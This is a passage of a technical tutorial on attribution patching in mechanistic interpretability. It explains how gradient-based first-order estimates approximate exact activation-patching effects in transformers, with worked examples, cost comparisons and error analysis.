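# Estimating the importance of a neural network's components with gradients instead of recomputation

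## What a component's importance means and what it costs to measure exactly

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of intermediate calculations. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour by its internal workings, often want to know which of those calculations a given behaviour depends on. The direct way to find out is to change one intermediate result, run the rest of the network from there, and measure how much the output changes. But each such experiment covers only one intermediate result, and a large language model has billions of them. Attribution patching replaces most of the experiments with estimates, based on derivatives, of how much the output would change.

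### Components and the metric

A neural network can be viewed as a graph. Each node is a component, meaning any intermediate quantity that can be changed separately from the rest, and an arrow runs from one component to another when the first's output is used directly to calculate the second. A component's activation is the value it takes on a given input, which may be one number or a vector. The experimenter chooses how finely to divide the network. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) point out in AtP\* that a node can be a whole layer or a much smaller part, though using smaller parts takes more computation.

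Most of the work in this area concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each token position, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this stream and adds to it. The additions come from attention heads, which move information between positions, and from a feed-forward block, or MLP, whose units are called neurons. The network converts the final vector at the last position into one score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more probable the network makes it as the next token. Heads, neurons and layers can all be components. The same head at two positions in the text counts as two components if the experimenter changes them separately.

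The natural next word after "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" is "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied sentences of this kind in GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. The task has since become a standard test case. The model ranked the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences.

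Measuring importance requires a single number that captures the behaviour. This metric, M, is here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A component that raises the logits of all names equally leaves M unchanged, so M isolates the choice between the two names. *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for the widely used interpretability library TransformerLens, reports M = 3.34 for GPT-2 small on an almost identical sentence, with "shops" in place of "store". Because the difference in logits equals the difference in log-probabilities, "Mary" is about 28 times as probable as "John" on that sentence.

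Probability is a less consistent measure. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. They trust the logit difference most but advise computing several metrics, since each takes almost no extra computation once the network has run. M can also be a reward instead of a measure of word predictions. *reward-lens* (2026) describes a library that applies the same methods to reward models, which score answers according to human preferences.

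### The exact effect

Besides the clean input, on which the behaviour occurs, the experiment needs a corrupted input that differs from it in one detail. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* pairs the sentence above with "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave the bag to", for which the right answer is "John". On the "shops" version of this corrupted sentence, M is −3.20. Changing one name changes M by 6.54, and the aim is to find the components through which that change passes.

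Choose one component and one run of the network. Let a be the component's activation in that run and let a + δ be the value that the experimenter puts in its place, so that the patch difference δ is the replacement minus the original. M(a) is the metric in the unaltered run. M(a + δ) is the metric when the component takes the new value and the network recomputes everything that depends on it. The exact effect is

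Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a).

Components before or alongside the chosen one keep their values. Later components change in response, so Δ includes both the chosen component's direct contribution to the output and its indirect effect through them.

Activation patching is the procedure that measures Δ. For one attention head in the John and Mary example it goes as follows:

1. Run the network on the clean sentence and record M.
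2. Run it on the corrupted sentence and store the activations.
3. Start the clean sentence again, and when the calculation reaches the chosen head, overwrite its output with the stored output from the corrupted run.
4. Let the remaining layers compute their results from the altered value.
5. Read M and subtract the clean value.
6. Go back to step 3 for the next component.

Noising, the method used here, puts a corrupted activation into the clean run. A large drop in M indicates that the component is necessary for the behaviour. Denoising puts a clean activation into the corrupted run, and a large rise in M indicates that this activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour.

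The logic comes from causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for measuring how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable. For instance, a drug may affect patients directly and also indirectly, by changing how much aspirin they take. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) applied this method to language models, with the input as the treatment and neurons as the intermediate variables.

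A matched pair of inputs lets us rule out many positions without testing them. The example sentence has 15 tokens, counting the marker that opens the text, and its two versions differ only at the eleventh. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so all activations at the first ten positions are the same in both runs, and both δ and Δ are zero there. Nanda tested the remaining positions by denoising, replacing the whole residual stream at one layer and one position at a time. In the early layers, the second name's position was decisive. Around layers 7 and 8, the information moved to the final position, where the network makes its prediction.

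The same experiment cannot isolate processing that the two sentences share, such as how the network recognises that a name should come next. Finding the components responsible for this requires a different corrupted input, such as one with three unrelated names.

Scores are easier to compare as a share of the full gap between the clean and corrupted runs. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, divide the change in the logit difference by this gap, so that 0 means no effect and 1 a complete one. Suppose that noising one head lowered M from 3.34 to 2.03. Then Δ would be −1.31, or 20% of the gap of 6.54. Such percentages can overstate a component's importance. If a denoising patch only destroyed the network's ability to tell the names apart, M would rise from −3.20 to about 0, almost halfway to the clean value, although the patch had restored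 nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend also looking at the two logits separately.

The sign of Δ shows whether a component favours or opposes the correct answer. Wang and colleagues found two heads in GPT-2 small that oppose the correct name, so removing their contribution raises the logit difference. To rank components by importance, Kramár and colleagues average Δ over many input pairs and take the absolute value. They average because Δ for a single pair can reflect incidental features of that pair. For example, a constant term in GPT-2 small favours "John" over "Mary" by about 1 logit in every sentence, and it cancels only when each sentence also appears with the names exchanged.

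An exact measurement gives the result of an intervention, which is narrower than the component's role in the network. Wang and colleagues also found backup heads, which contribute little in a normal run and take over when the experimenter disables the main ones. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which such compensation made up for about 70% of the loss. A head that contributes a lot in a normal run can therefore have a modest Δ, and an estimate that reproduces Δ perfectly will understate its contribution by the same amount.

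### What to put in the activation's place

The formula works for any replacement value. δ is −a when the replacement is zero, and the mean minus a when the replacement is a mean. The two replacements measure different effects, and the resulting scores can differ widely.

A component can be removed by setting its activation to zero, but Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results. Later components may rely on the average activation as a constant, which zeroing also removes. They preferred to replace the activation with its mean over a set of reference sentences. This removes whatever varies within the set, such as which name a head passes on, and keeps whatever is constant, such as the fact that it passes on a name. Using the activation from a matched input changes even less, because it affects only what follows from the one detail in which the inputs differ.

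Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement can do harm. It can delete information that later components need, or it can give them misleading information, such as a value that fits a different input or no input at all. Only the deletion reflects the component's contribution. To reduce the second kind of harm, Li and Janson search for the constant that damages the network's predictions least. On the John and Mary task, they applied each replacement to the attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small and measured how far the predictions moved from those of the intact model. For the median component, the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero did. On their reading, most of the damage measured with zeros comes from the misleading information that the zeros introduce.

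They also compared the component ranking from each replacement with the ranking from matched inputs, which here meant the same sentence with random names.

| Replacement value | Question | Rank correlation with matched inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Activation on a matched input | Does the differing detail reach the output through this component? | 1 |
| Least damaging constant | How well could the network do with no information from this component? | 0.907 |
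| Activation on a random input from the task | Does it matter that the value belongs to this particular input? | 0.828 |
| Mean over the task's inputs | Does the part that varies between inputs matter? | 0.825 |
| Zero | What happens if the component contributes nothing? | 0.590 |

The last column measures agreement with matched inputs, which are only one choice among several. A correlation of 0.59 means that two people could measure the importance of this model's components without error and still report noticeably different lists of the important ones.

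Importance scores also depend on how the input is corrupted. Zhang and Nanda compared swapping a key word for a related one with adding random noise to the key word's internal representation. In a test of factual recall on GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small, noise produced a clear peak of importance in the MLP blocks around layer 16, but swapping words did not. The peaks under noise were two to five times as high. They suspect that noise pushes the network into states that don't occur with ordinary text, and they recommend swapping words. Anyone who reports importance scores, measured or estimated, should therefore also report the replacement value, the corrupted input and the metric.

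### The cost

Measuring one component's effect exactly on one input pair takes one forward pass, which is a run of the network from input to output. Measuring N components on D input pairs takes D × (N + 2) passes, because each pair also requires an unaltered run on the clean input and another on the corrupted input.

The number of passes is manageable when the model is small and the components are coarse. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so 146 passes cover all of them on one pair if each patch replaces a head's output at every position at once. Treating each head at each of the 15 positions as a separate component raises the number of patches to 2,160. Patching each of the model's 36,864 neurons at each position takes 552,960. For GPT-2 XL, Nanda's formula gives 120,000 patches for the heads alone on a 100-token text.

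Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neurons in Chinchilla 70B, a 2022 language model, on a text of 1,024 tokens, counting each neuron once per token position. The figure is the product of 80 layers, 32,768 neurons per layer (4 × 8,192) and 1,024 positions, using the model's dimensions from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). At an illustrative rate of a thousand forward passes per second, one input pair would take 31 days. A hundred pairs, a modest number for an average, would take eight and a half years.

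A patched run can start at the patched layer, since nothing before it changes, and this saves about half of the computation if the components are spread evenly over the layers. Positions before the first difference between the inputs need no patches. Even with these savings, the work grows in proportion to the number of components. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), which studies models that turn images and instructions into robot movements, names the extra pass for every layer and position as the main drawback of activation patching. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses gradient-based scores because its analysis covers too many components to patch one by one.

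Exact measurement is practical when the components are few and large and the texts are short, and Kramár and colleagues say their faster method offers no benefit in that case. For neurons, for heads at single positions, or for averages over many inputs, the experimenter needs an estimate that takes no more computation per input pair as the number of components grows. The gradient of M provides one, because a single backward pass gives the derivative of M with respect to every activation.

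## Computing the estimate for every component at once

The gradient of M with respect to an activation is a list of slopes, one for each coordinate. Each slope is the rate at which M changes when that coordinate moves slightly and the network recomputes everything after it. Multiplying each slope by the actual change in its coordinate and adding the products gives an estimate of the exact effect.

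### The first-order formula

If a component's activation is a single number, and the input and all earlier activations are held fixed, M is a function of that number and its graph is a curve. Activation patching computes M at two points, a and a + δ. Attribution patching computes M and the slope of the curve at a, then follows the tangent line to estimate M at a + δ. If the slope is 0.5 and the activation falls by 1, attribution patching estimates that M falls by 0.5.

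For an activation with several coordinates, Taylor's theorem gives

M(a + δ) = M(a) + ∇M(a)·δ + terms in δ² and higher powers.

Subtracting M(a) from both sides and dropping the higher terms leaves the first-order estimate:

Δ ≈ ∇M(a)·δ = Σⱼ (∂M/∂aⱼ) δⱼ.

The two sides are equal if M is linear between the two activation values. Otherwise the error depends on how strongly M curves and how large δ is. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) derives the same expression for the connections between components. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) starts from this estimate and tries to improve it, on models of up to 32 billion parameters.

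### Why one backward pass is enough

Activation patching needs a separate run for each component because each patch starts at a different place, and the network has to compute its effects from there. All those effects feed into the same number, M, so backpropagation, the standard algorithm for calculating gradients, can start from M and work back towards the input.

The backward pass begins with the slopes of M with respect to the logits. When M is the logit difference, these are 1 for "Mary", −1 for "John" and 0 for every other token. From them it calculates the slopes for the last layer, then for the layer before, and so on. At each activation it adds up the contributions from everything the activation feeds into.

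Suppose a network has two activations, a and b, with b = 3a and M = a + 2b. The slope of M with respect to b is 2. The slope with respect to a is 7, which is 1 from the direct contribution plus 3 × 2 = 6 from the contribution through b. The algorithm has already calculated the 2 when it reaches a. In a large network, too, it calculates each slope using slopes it has already worked out. A backward pass therefore takes only about twice as much computation as a forward pass, however many components the experimenter wants to score.

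Training uses the same algorithm to find the slopes of an error measure with respect to the network's weights, and it computes the slopes with respect to activations along the way. Syed and colleagues point out that one ordinary backward pass in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, produces all the activation slopes. The experimenter only has to make the software keep them.

The slope of 7 includes the effect that a has through b. The gradient in a transformer also includes indirect effects, and Kramár and colleagues write it as a sum over all paths from the component to the output. Attribution scores therefore include a component's indirect effects, but only in a linear approximation. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026), which applies the method to how language models refuse harmful requests, goes too far in saying that the scores cannot show these effects.

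### The procedure

For noising, where a corrupted activation goes into the clean run, the whole calculation is short:

```
clean = activations from a forward pass on the clean input
M     = metric, computed from that pass's output
grad  = gradient of M for every stored activation   # one backward pass
corr  = activations from a forward pass on the corrupted input

for each component c:
    delta    = corr[c] - clean[c]
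    score[c] = sum over coordinates of grad[c] * delta
```

The loop only subtracts, multiplies and adds stored numbers, without running the network again. The two matched inputs must have the same number of tokens for the subtraction, so that each position in one has a counterpart in the other. Several pairs can share a batch. If the experimenter sums the metric M over the pairs and runs one backward pass, each activation still gets the gradient of its own pair's metric, because the pairs do not influence one another.

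Denoising swaps the two inputs. Nanda's original version uses denoising and multiplies clean minus corrupted activations by the gradient from the corrupted run. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) writes out both the noising and denoising versions. In each, the gradient comes from the run that receives the patch, although it could also come from the other run.

Suppose three neurons in one layer have the following values:

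| Neuron | Clean activation | Corrupted activation | δ | Gradient in the clean run | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| C | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | −1 | −1.5 |

Neuron B has by far the steepest gradient, so a small change in its activation would move M more than the same change in A or C. A ranking by gradient alone would therefore put B first. But B's activation is the same on both inputs, so patching it would change nothing, and its score is zero. C has the largest score in magnitude, although its gradient is a quarter as steep as B's.

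### Adding scores up

The three scores sum to −2, which is the first-order estimate for replacing all three neurons together. A first-order expansion has one term per variable, and each term depends only on that variable's own slope and change (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2021, *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods*). An experimenter can therefore store the product of slope and change for each coordinate and add the products up later. A head's score over the whole text is the sum of its scores at each position, and an attention layer's score is the sum of its heads' scores. Nanda adds scores across components only within the same layer, since a change in one layer partly causes the changes in the next.

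Positive and negative terms can cancel in such a sum. If one coordinate of a head's output contributes 3 and another −3, the head's score is 0. This is the right estimate for the effect of a patch that replaces the head's whole output, because the two contributions offset each other to first order. Adding absolute values instead gives 6, which measures how much the head's coordinates matter separately. *GAUGE* (2026), a method for classifiers that combine several kinds of input, uses the same first-order term and treats the cancellation as a problem to correct.

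### How much computation it saves

Nanda's figure of 120,000 patches for the heads of GPT-2 XL comes from multiplying 48 layers, 25 heads per layer and 100 token positions. Each patch requires a forward pass. Attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass, which together require about as much computation as four forward passes, plus some multiplications that add a negligible amount. It therefore takes about 30,000 times less computation than running every patch.

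Nanda calls such comparisons somewhat unfair because patching can be done more efficiently. One could first patch each head at all positions together, which takes 1,200 passes, and then patch only the important heads position by position. The gradient method's gain over that first stage alone is a factor of 300. Starting each patched run at the patched layer would roughly halve the gain in either comparison.

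The speedup grows with the number of components. For the 2.7 billion neurons of Chinchilla 70B, the estimate is about 675 million times as fast as patching each neuron, which cuts the time per input pair from 31 days to about 4 milliseconds. A model with 32 layers and one component per layer needs only 32 patches, so the estimate is only eight times as fast. Both methods must be rerun for each input pair, so averaging over more pairs doesn't change the speedup.

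### Which activations to score

The backward pass computes the gradients for all components, so scoring small components takes almost no more computation than scoring large ones. A linear estimate also tends to be more accurate for small components. Kramár and colleagues score four parts of each attention head separately at each position. The query and key vectors determine which positions the head reads from, the value vector holds the information it moves, and the fourth part is the head's output. Zhang and colleagues score individual neurons, tens of thousands per layer in the largest model.

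A neuron can be scored at the weighted sum of its inputs or at its output, which is that sum passed through a nonlinear function such as ReLU. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. An exact patch has the same effect at either place, because replacing the sum also replaces the output, but the estimate can differ. Suppose the sum is −1 on the clean input and 3 on the corrupted one, so the output rises from 0 to 3, and suppose M rises by 0.5 per unit of output. The exact effect is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. Scoring the output gives the same value, but scoring the sum gives 0, because the slope of ReLU at −1 is zero.

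Kramár and colleagues therefore score neurons after the nonlinearity. The patch then accounts for the nonlinear step exactly, and the linear approximation applies only to the computation after it.

### Which metric to differentiate

The choice between logit difference and log-probability as the output metric also affects the error of the gradient estimate. The logit difference is a linear function of the final logits, so computing it from them adds no error. The log-probability of the right answer can add error because it is nonlinear, levelling off near zero as the network becomes confident.

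The John and Mary sentence illustrates the size of this effect. If, for simplicity, only the two names can come next, the log-probability of "Mary" is −0.03 at the clean logit difference of 3.34 and −3.24 at the corrupted value of −3.20. A patch that carried the whole change would therefore lower the log-probability by 3.2. But the slope of the log-probability with respect to the logit difference is only 0.034 at the clean value, so even a perfect estimate of the change in logit difference, −6.54, would give an estimated drop of 0.22.

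In this two-name case, the slope of 0.034 scales every component's score equally, so the ranking on a single input pair stays the same. A ranking averaged over many pairs can change, because pairs on which the network is confident get little weight. Kramár and colleagues used the negative log-probability in their main experiments. When they compared three metrics on Pythia-12B, a language model with 12 billion parameters, they found little sign that the method was sensitive to the choice. They also note that the logit difference depends on which wrong answer the experimenter picks, which is a weakness because several continuations may be plausible.

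The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, is a popular metric for comparing a patched network's predictions with the original ones. Syed and colleagues explain why it cannot be combined with a gradient from the unpatched run. Without a patch, the two distributions are identical, so the divergence is at its minimum of zero. The gradient at a minimum is zero, so every component gets a score of zero.

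### Averaging over inputs

Scores usually come from many input pairs, and their signs may differ from pair to pair. Suppose that over four pairs component P scores 1, 1, 1 and 1, and component Q scores 3, −3, 3 and −3. The order of two operations decides which of them ranks higher:

| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Average first, then take the absolute value | 1 | 0 |
| Take absolute values first, then average | 1 | 3 |

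Kramár and colleagues define true importance in the first way but use the second for their estimates, as Syed and colleagues do. They do this because estimates are imprecise, and when large positive and negative numbers nearly cancel, small errors can make an important component look unimportant.

They measure cancellation by dividing the size of the summed effects by the sum of the individual effects' sizes and subtracting the result from 1, which gives 0 for P and 1 for Q. They found frequent cancellation over 120 input pairs of the John and Mary type, but did not test how many important components would be overlooked without the switch.

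The average of absolute values is never smaller than the absolute value of the average, so it can overstate importance by the first definition, and errors that vary in sign no longer average out. This is acceptable when listing candidates for exact measurement, since the measurement shows which components ranked too high. The experimenter has to keep the signs to find out whether a component raises or lowers a reward on average.

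### Replacement by zero and the origin in pruning

If the replacement is zero, δ = −a and the formula becomes

Δ ≈ −∇M(a)·a,

or minus the gradient times the activation. No corrupted input is necessary, so one forward and one backward pass are enough. For the three neurons in the example the scores are now −1, −4 and 0.5. Neuron B, which scored zero with the matched input, comes first. It contributes a lot to M, but nothing to the difference between the two inputs.

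Versions of this product appear in several fields. Deng and colleagues list gradient times input among the established methods for scoring the pixels of an image. This is the formula above applied to the input layer, apart from the sign. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (2024) multiplies the gradient by a component's parameters to estimate the effect of removing that component, and uses this estimate as a baseline for its own method.

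The oldest use of the estimate is in pruning, which makes networks smaller by removing parts that contribute little. In 1988, Mozer and Smolensky estimated the relevance of each unit in a network by attaching a multiplier to its output and taking the derivative of the error with respect to that multiplier. This derivative equals the gradient times the activation. Kramár and colleagues trace their own formula to two papers on making image networks faster, by Figurnov and colleagues (2016) and Molchanov and colleagues (2017), and to Nanda's post. Nanda developed attribution patching during a project at the AI company Anthropic and took the replacement from a matched input, so that the score reflects one specific difference between two texts. Interpretability researchers use the ranking to find the most important components to study, rather than the least important ones to remove.

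### Rewards as metrics

The formula requires M to have a derivative with respect to the activation, so every step from the component to the metric must respond gradually to small changes. Isolated kinks, such as ReLU's at zero, do little harm in practice because activations seldom fall exactly on them and the software assigns a slope there anyway.

A reward model meets the requirement. It is usually a language model whose last layer produces a single number instead of a score for each token. *reward-lens* gives the last step as r = w·h + b, where h is the final activation, w is a fixed vector of weights and b is a constant. The reward r can replace M with no other change to the procedure. A value function, which is a network output that predicts future reward, can replace M in the same way.

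Published examples of patching with a reward as the metric are closer to exact measurement than to the gradient estimate. The *reward-lens* library swaps activations between a preferred and a rejected answer and recomputes the reward. It also offers a fast score, component attribution, which multiplies each component's output by w. On two reward models, the rank correlation between this score and the exact effects averaged −0.256 and −0.027, so the score was useless for predicting them. This poor result does not carry over to attribution patching, because component attribution counts only a component's direct contribution, while the gradient also includes what later layers do with its output.

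Many rewards have no usable derivative. If a language model writes a program and a test suite grades it, a small change in an activation shifts the probabilities of the tokens slightly, but any particular program either stays the same or changes abruptly. Nor does the test suite pass a gradient back to the model. The average reward over all possible answers does change smoothly. Let p(y | a) be the probability of answer y and R(y) its reward. Then

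J(a) = Σ_y p(y | a) R(y), and ∇J(a) = Σ_y p(y | a) R(y) ∇log p(y | a).

The second sum is an average over answers sampled from the model. The experimenter samples answers in the clean run, has each one graded, and multiplies the gradient of its log-probability by its reward. The mean of these products estimates ∇J(a) without requiring the derivative of R, and this estimate is then multiplied by δ as usual.

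For example, suppose a model chooses between two answers. It chooses the first, which has reward 1, with probability 0.8, and the second has reward 0. The slope of the first answer's log-probability with respect to its logit is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. The average of reward times slope is therefore 0.8 × 1 × 0.2 = 0.16, which equals the slope of the expected reward.

*Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012) applies this technique to the settings of an ad placement system, and the algebra is the same for activations. The method needs one backward pass per sampled answer, and the result is noisy with few samples. Subtracting a typical reward from each R(y) reduces the noise without changing the expected result. The patch has to stay within the prompt because sampled answers differ, so their positions have no fixed counterpart in the corrupted run.

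A simpler solution is to replace the reward with a differentiable quantity that tends to change with it. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* measures refusal with a logit difference, and *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) extends attribution patching to outputs of several tokens. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that make it follow instructions, a behaviour that no single token captures. They averaged the difference between a middle layer's activations with and without an instruction, and used similarity to the resulting vector as their metric. They then applied the first-order formula to the model's weights, with δ as the change in those weights from additional training. A metric taken from a middle layer gives every later component a score of zero, because later components can't affect it.

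Any differentiable substitute for the reward may be sensitive to a component that doesn't affect the reward itself. Exact patching needs no derivative, so the experimenter can use it to test the highest-scoring components on the original reward, with enough sampled answers to separate a real effect from chance.

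## Choosing the point at which to take the derivative

The exact effect of a patch is the difference between the metric's values M(a) and M(a′), where a is the component's activation before the patch and a′ = a + δ is its replacement. A tangent line at either point can estimate this difference. Attribution patching normally uses the slope at a. The slope at a′ gives another estimate, usually with an error in the opposite direction. Taylor's theorem applies equally to both. Experimenters use the slope at a because one backward pass computes it for every component, whereas the slope at a′ takes a separate run for each.

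The slope at a′ is different from the gradient from the run on the other input. The component has the value a′ in that run too, but the other activations have also changed, so the gradient there estimates a different exact effect.

### Two tangent lines for one difference

The errors of the two estimates follow from expanding M around each point in turn. Around a, Taylor's theorem gives

M(a′) = M(a) + ∇M(a)·δ + ½ δᵀH(a)δ + third-order terms.

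H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of M with respect to the activation, and δᵀHδ measures how strongly M curves in the direction of the patch. For a single number it is the second derivative times δ². Going back from a′ to a is a step of −δ, so the expansion around a′ is

M(a) = M(a′) − ∇M(a′)·δ + ½ δᵀH(a′)δ + third-order terms.

Solving both equations for Δ = M(a′) − M(a) gives

Δ = ∇M(a)·δ + ½ δᵀH(a)δ + …
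Δ = ∇M(a′)·δ − ½ δᵀH(a′)δ + …

If M is smooth, the two Hessians differ by an amount proportional to δ, which affects only the third-order terms. To second order, then, the errors have the same size and opposite signs. The two estimates differ by δᵀHδ, and the error cancels in their average:

Δ = ½ (∇M(a) + ∇M(a′))·δ + third-order terms.

For example, let M = a², with a = 1 and a′ = 1.5. The exact effect is 2.25 − 1 = 1.25. The slope of a² is 2a, which is 2 at the start and 3 at the end. Multiplying by δ = 0.5 gives estimates of 1.0 and 1.5, which are 0.25 too low and 0.25 too high. They differ by δᵀHδ = 0.5 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.5, and their average is exactly 1.25.

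The average is exact here because the third derivative of a² is zero. With M = a³ and the same two activations, the estimates are 1.5 and 3.375, and the exact effect is 2.375. The average of 2.4375 is too high by 0.0625, while the single estimates are off by about 0.9 and 1. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, bound the third-order terms by assuming that the Hessian H changes at a rate of at most L₃ along the path from a to a′. Adding ½ δᵀHδ to the estimate at a then leaves an error of at most L₃‖δ‖³/6, where ‖δ‖ is the length of δ. Under the same assumption, the average of the two endpoint estimates has an error of at most L₃‖δ‖³/12, which is half that bound.

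The two errors can still nearly cancel when the patch is large. In the two-name case from the previous section, the slope at the clean value gave an estimated fall of 0.22 in the log-probability of "Mary", while the exact fall was 3.21. At the corrupted value, the slope is 0.96 and the estimated fall is 6.28. Neither estimate is usable alone, but their average is 3.25. The average is accurate here because the curve bends in much the same way on either side of its midpoint. Averaging fails for an attention weight that a patch moves from near 0 to near 1, because the slope is close to zero at both ends.

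If M curves in the same direction all the way from a to a′, the exact effect lies between the two estimates. Syed and colleagues moved the activation of one connection gradually from its clean to its corrupted value and plotted the metric. The curve was concave (its slope kept decreasing), so the slope at the clean end overestimated the effect, and the slope at the corrupted end would have underestimated it.

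Zhang and colleagues, who take the gradient in the clean run, found that many components' errors on a single prompt have the same sign, so they do not average out across components. If these errors come mainly from the second-order term, taking the gradient at a′ instead would shift all those scores in the same direction and give them errors of the opposite sign.

### Why the gradient comes from the unpatched run

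Zhang and colleagues write the metric as a function F(t₁, …, t_N), with one number per component. Setting tᵢ to 0 leaves component i alone, while setting it to 1 adds the component's whole patch difference, and the later layers are then recomputed. With three components, the settings form a cube. The clean run is the corner (0, 0, 0), and the runs with one component replaced are the neighbouring corners (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Each component's exact effect is the change in F along the edge from the clean run to that component's corner.

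All three edges start at the same corner, so a single backward pass there gives the slope along each of them. Nanda explains the method's speed the same way, noting that the derivative is taken at the same unpatched run for every activation. The edges end at three different corners, so measuring the slopes there takes three runs, each with its own backward pass that supplies only one of the slopes.

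Computing the slope at the corner (1, 0, 0) requires running the network with the first component replaced, and the output of that run already gives M(a′). Subtracting M(a) yields the exact effect, so the slope is unnecessary. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, exact patching takes 146 forward passes per input pair. Adding a backward pass at each replaced value would bring the total to the equivalent of 434 forward passes, but would only estimate effects that the first 146 had already measured. Attribution patching takes the equivalent of 4. Averaging the slopes at the two endpoints therefore helps explain the error of a one-sided estimate, but it isn't a practical way to correct it.

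The gradient in the clean run also doesn't depend on the corrupted input, so comparing one sentence with a hundred variants requires running the clean sentence forward and backward once and each variant forward once. This takes as much computation as 103 forward passes. Measuring the same effects exactly for 144 heads would take 14,501 forward passes.

Because the estimate is linear in δ, the average score over several replacements equals the score for their average, which is not generally true of exact effects. Suppose again that M = a² and a = 1, with replacements 0.5 and 1.5. The exact effects are −0.75 and 1.25, which average 0.25, while replacing a with the mean, 1, has no effect. The gradient estimates are −1 and 1. Their average, 0, matches the exact effect of the mean replacement but not the average exact effect of the two separate replacements. A signed average of attribution scores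 therefore cannot show whether swapping in individual values has a different average effect from swapping in their mean.

### What changes in the run on the other input

A backward pass on the corrupted input takes no more computation than one on the clean input, and it gives a gradient for every component at the value a′. However, these gradients are not taken at the second endpoint of a noising patch, because that endpoint has one corrupted activation in an otherwise clean run, whereas in the corrupted run the rest of the network has its corrupted values as well.

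Two components that multiply each other are enough to show the difference. Let M = xy, with x = y = 1 on the clean input and x = y = 0 on the corrupted one. Noising replaces x with 0 in the clean run, where y is 1, so M falls from 1 to 0 and the exact effect is −1. The slope with respect to x is y = 1, so the estimate is also 1 × (−1) = −1. Denoising replaces x with 1 in the corrupted run, where y is 0, so M stays at 0. The slope there is 0, so the estimate is also 0 × 1 = 0.

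Both estimates are exact. They differ because x affects the output only when y is present. The corrupted run's gradient would be wrong for noising, since it would give x a score of zero even though removing x destroys the output.

The function xy acts as an AND gate on these values, because the output is 1 only if both inputs are 1. An OR gate, which needs only one input to be 1, reverses the result. Its formula is M = x + y − xy, and its slope with respect to x is 1 − y. Noising x has no effect, because y alone keeps the output at 1. Denoising x raises the output from 0 to 1. Again, each run's gradient correctly predicts the effect of a patch into that run.

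| Run that supplies the gradient | x | y | Slope of AND in x | Slope of OR in x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Clean run with x replaced | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Corrupted run | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Noising x starts at the clean run and ends at the clean run with x set to its corrupted value. Both functions are linear in x when y is fixed, so their slopes in x are the same at these two endpoints. The corrupted run has the same value of x as the second endpoint, but its slopes differ, only because y has also changed.

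A second-order expansion separates the two causes in general. Suppose that the components lie side by side in one layer and together carry everything that differs between the inputs, so that the corrupted run is the corner of the cube opposite the clean run. Keep δ fixed as corrupted minus clean. Moving the gradient from the clean to the corrupted run then changes component i's estimate by approximately

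δᵢᵀHᵢᵢδᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ.

The first term is the component's own curvature, the same term that separates the estimates at the two endpoints of a single patch. The sum contains one interaction term for each of the other components. For xy, the curvature term is zero and the interaction is (−1) × 1 × (−1) = 1, which is the difference between the estimates of −1 and 0. In a layer with thousands of neurons, the sum has thousands of terms, so the interactions could outweigh the curvature even if each is small.

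Averaging the gradients of the two runs cancels the error from the component's own curvature but adds half of the interaction terms. In the AND example, the average score for x is −½, which matches neither the noising effect of −1 nor the denoising effect of 0. But y also scores −½, and the two scores sum to −1, the whole change in M between the runs. The average is therefore better understood as a way to divide the total change among the components.

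Such averages can still be useful for ranking. *SAGE* (2024) evaluates sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that split activations into more interpretable features. It uses a "clean-corrupt" variant instead of averaging the gradient over many intermediate points, because the variant takes less compute and earlier work found that the two methods perform comparably. That finding is empirical, and the AND example shows that an average over the clean and corrupt runs need not approximate the effect of any single patch.

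### AND and OR structures in language models

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the AND case with a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron that receives both words raises the logit of "Prize". The corrupted inputs are random words. Noising identifies the head, the neuron and both word representations as necessary. Denoising identifies only the neuron. Restoring "Nobel" has no effect while "Peace" is still missing, but restoring the neuron's output is enough, because its clean value already reflects both words.

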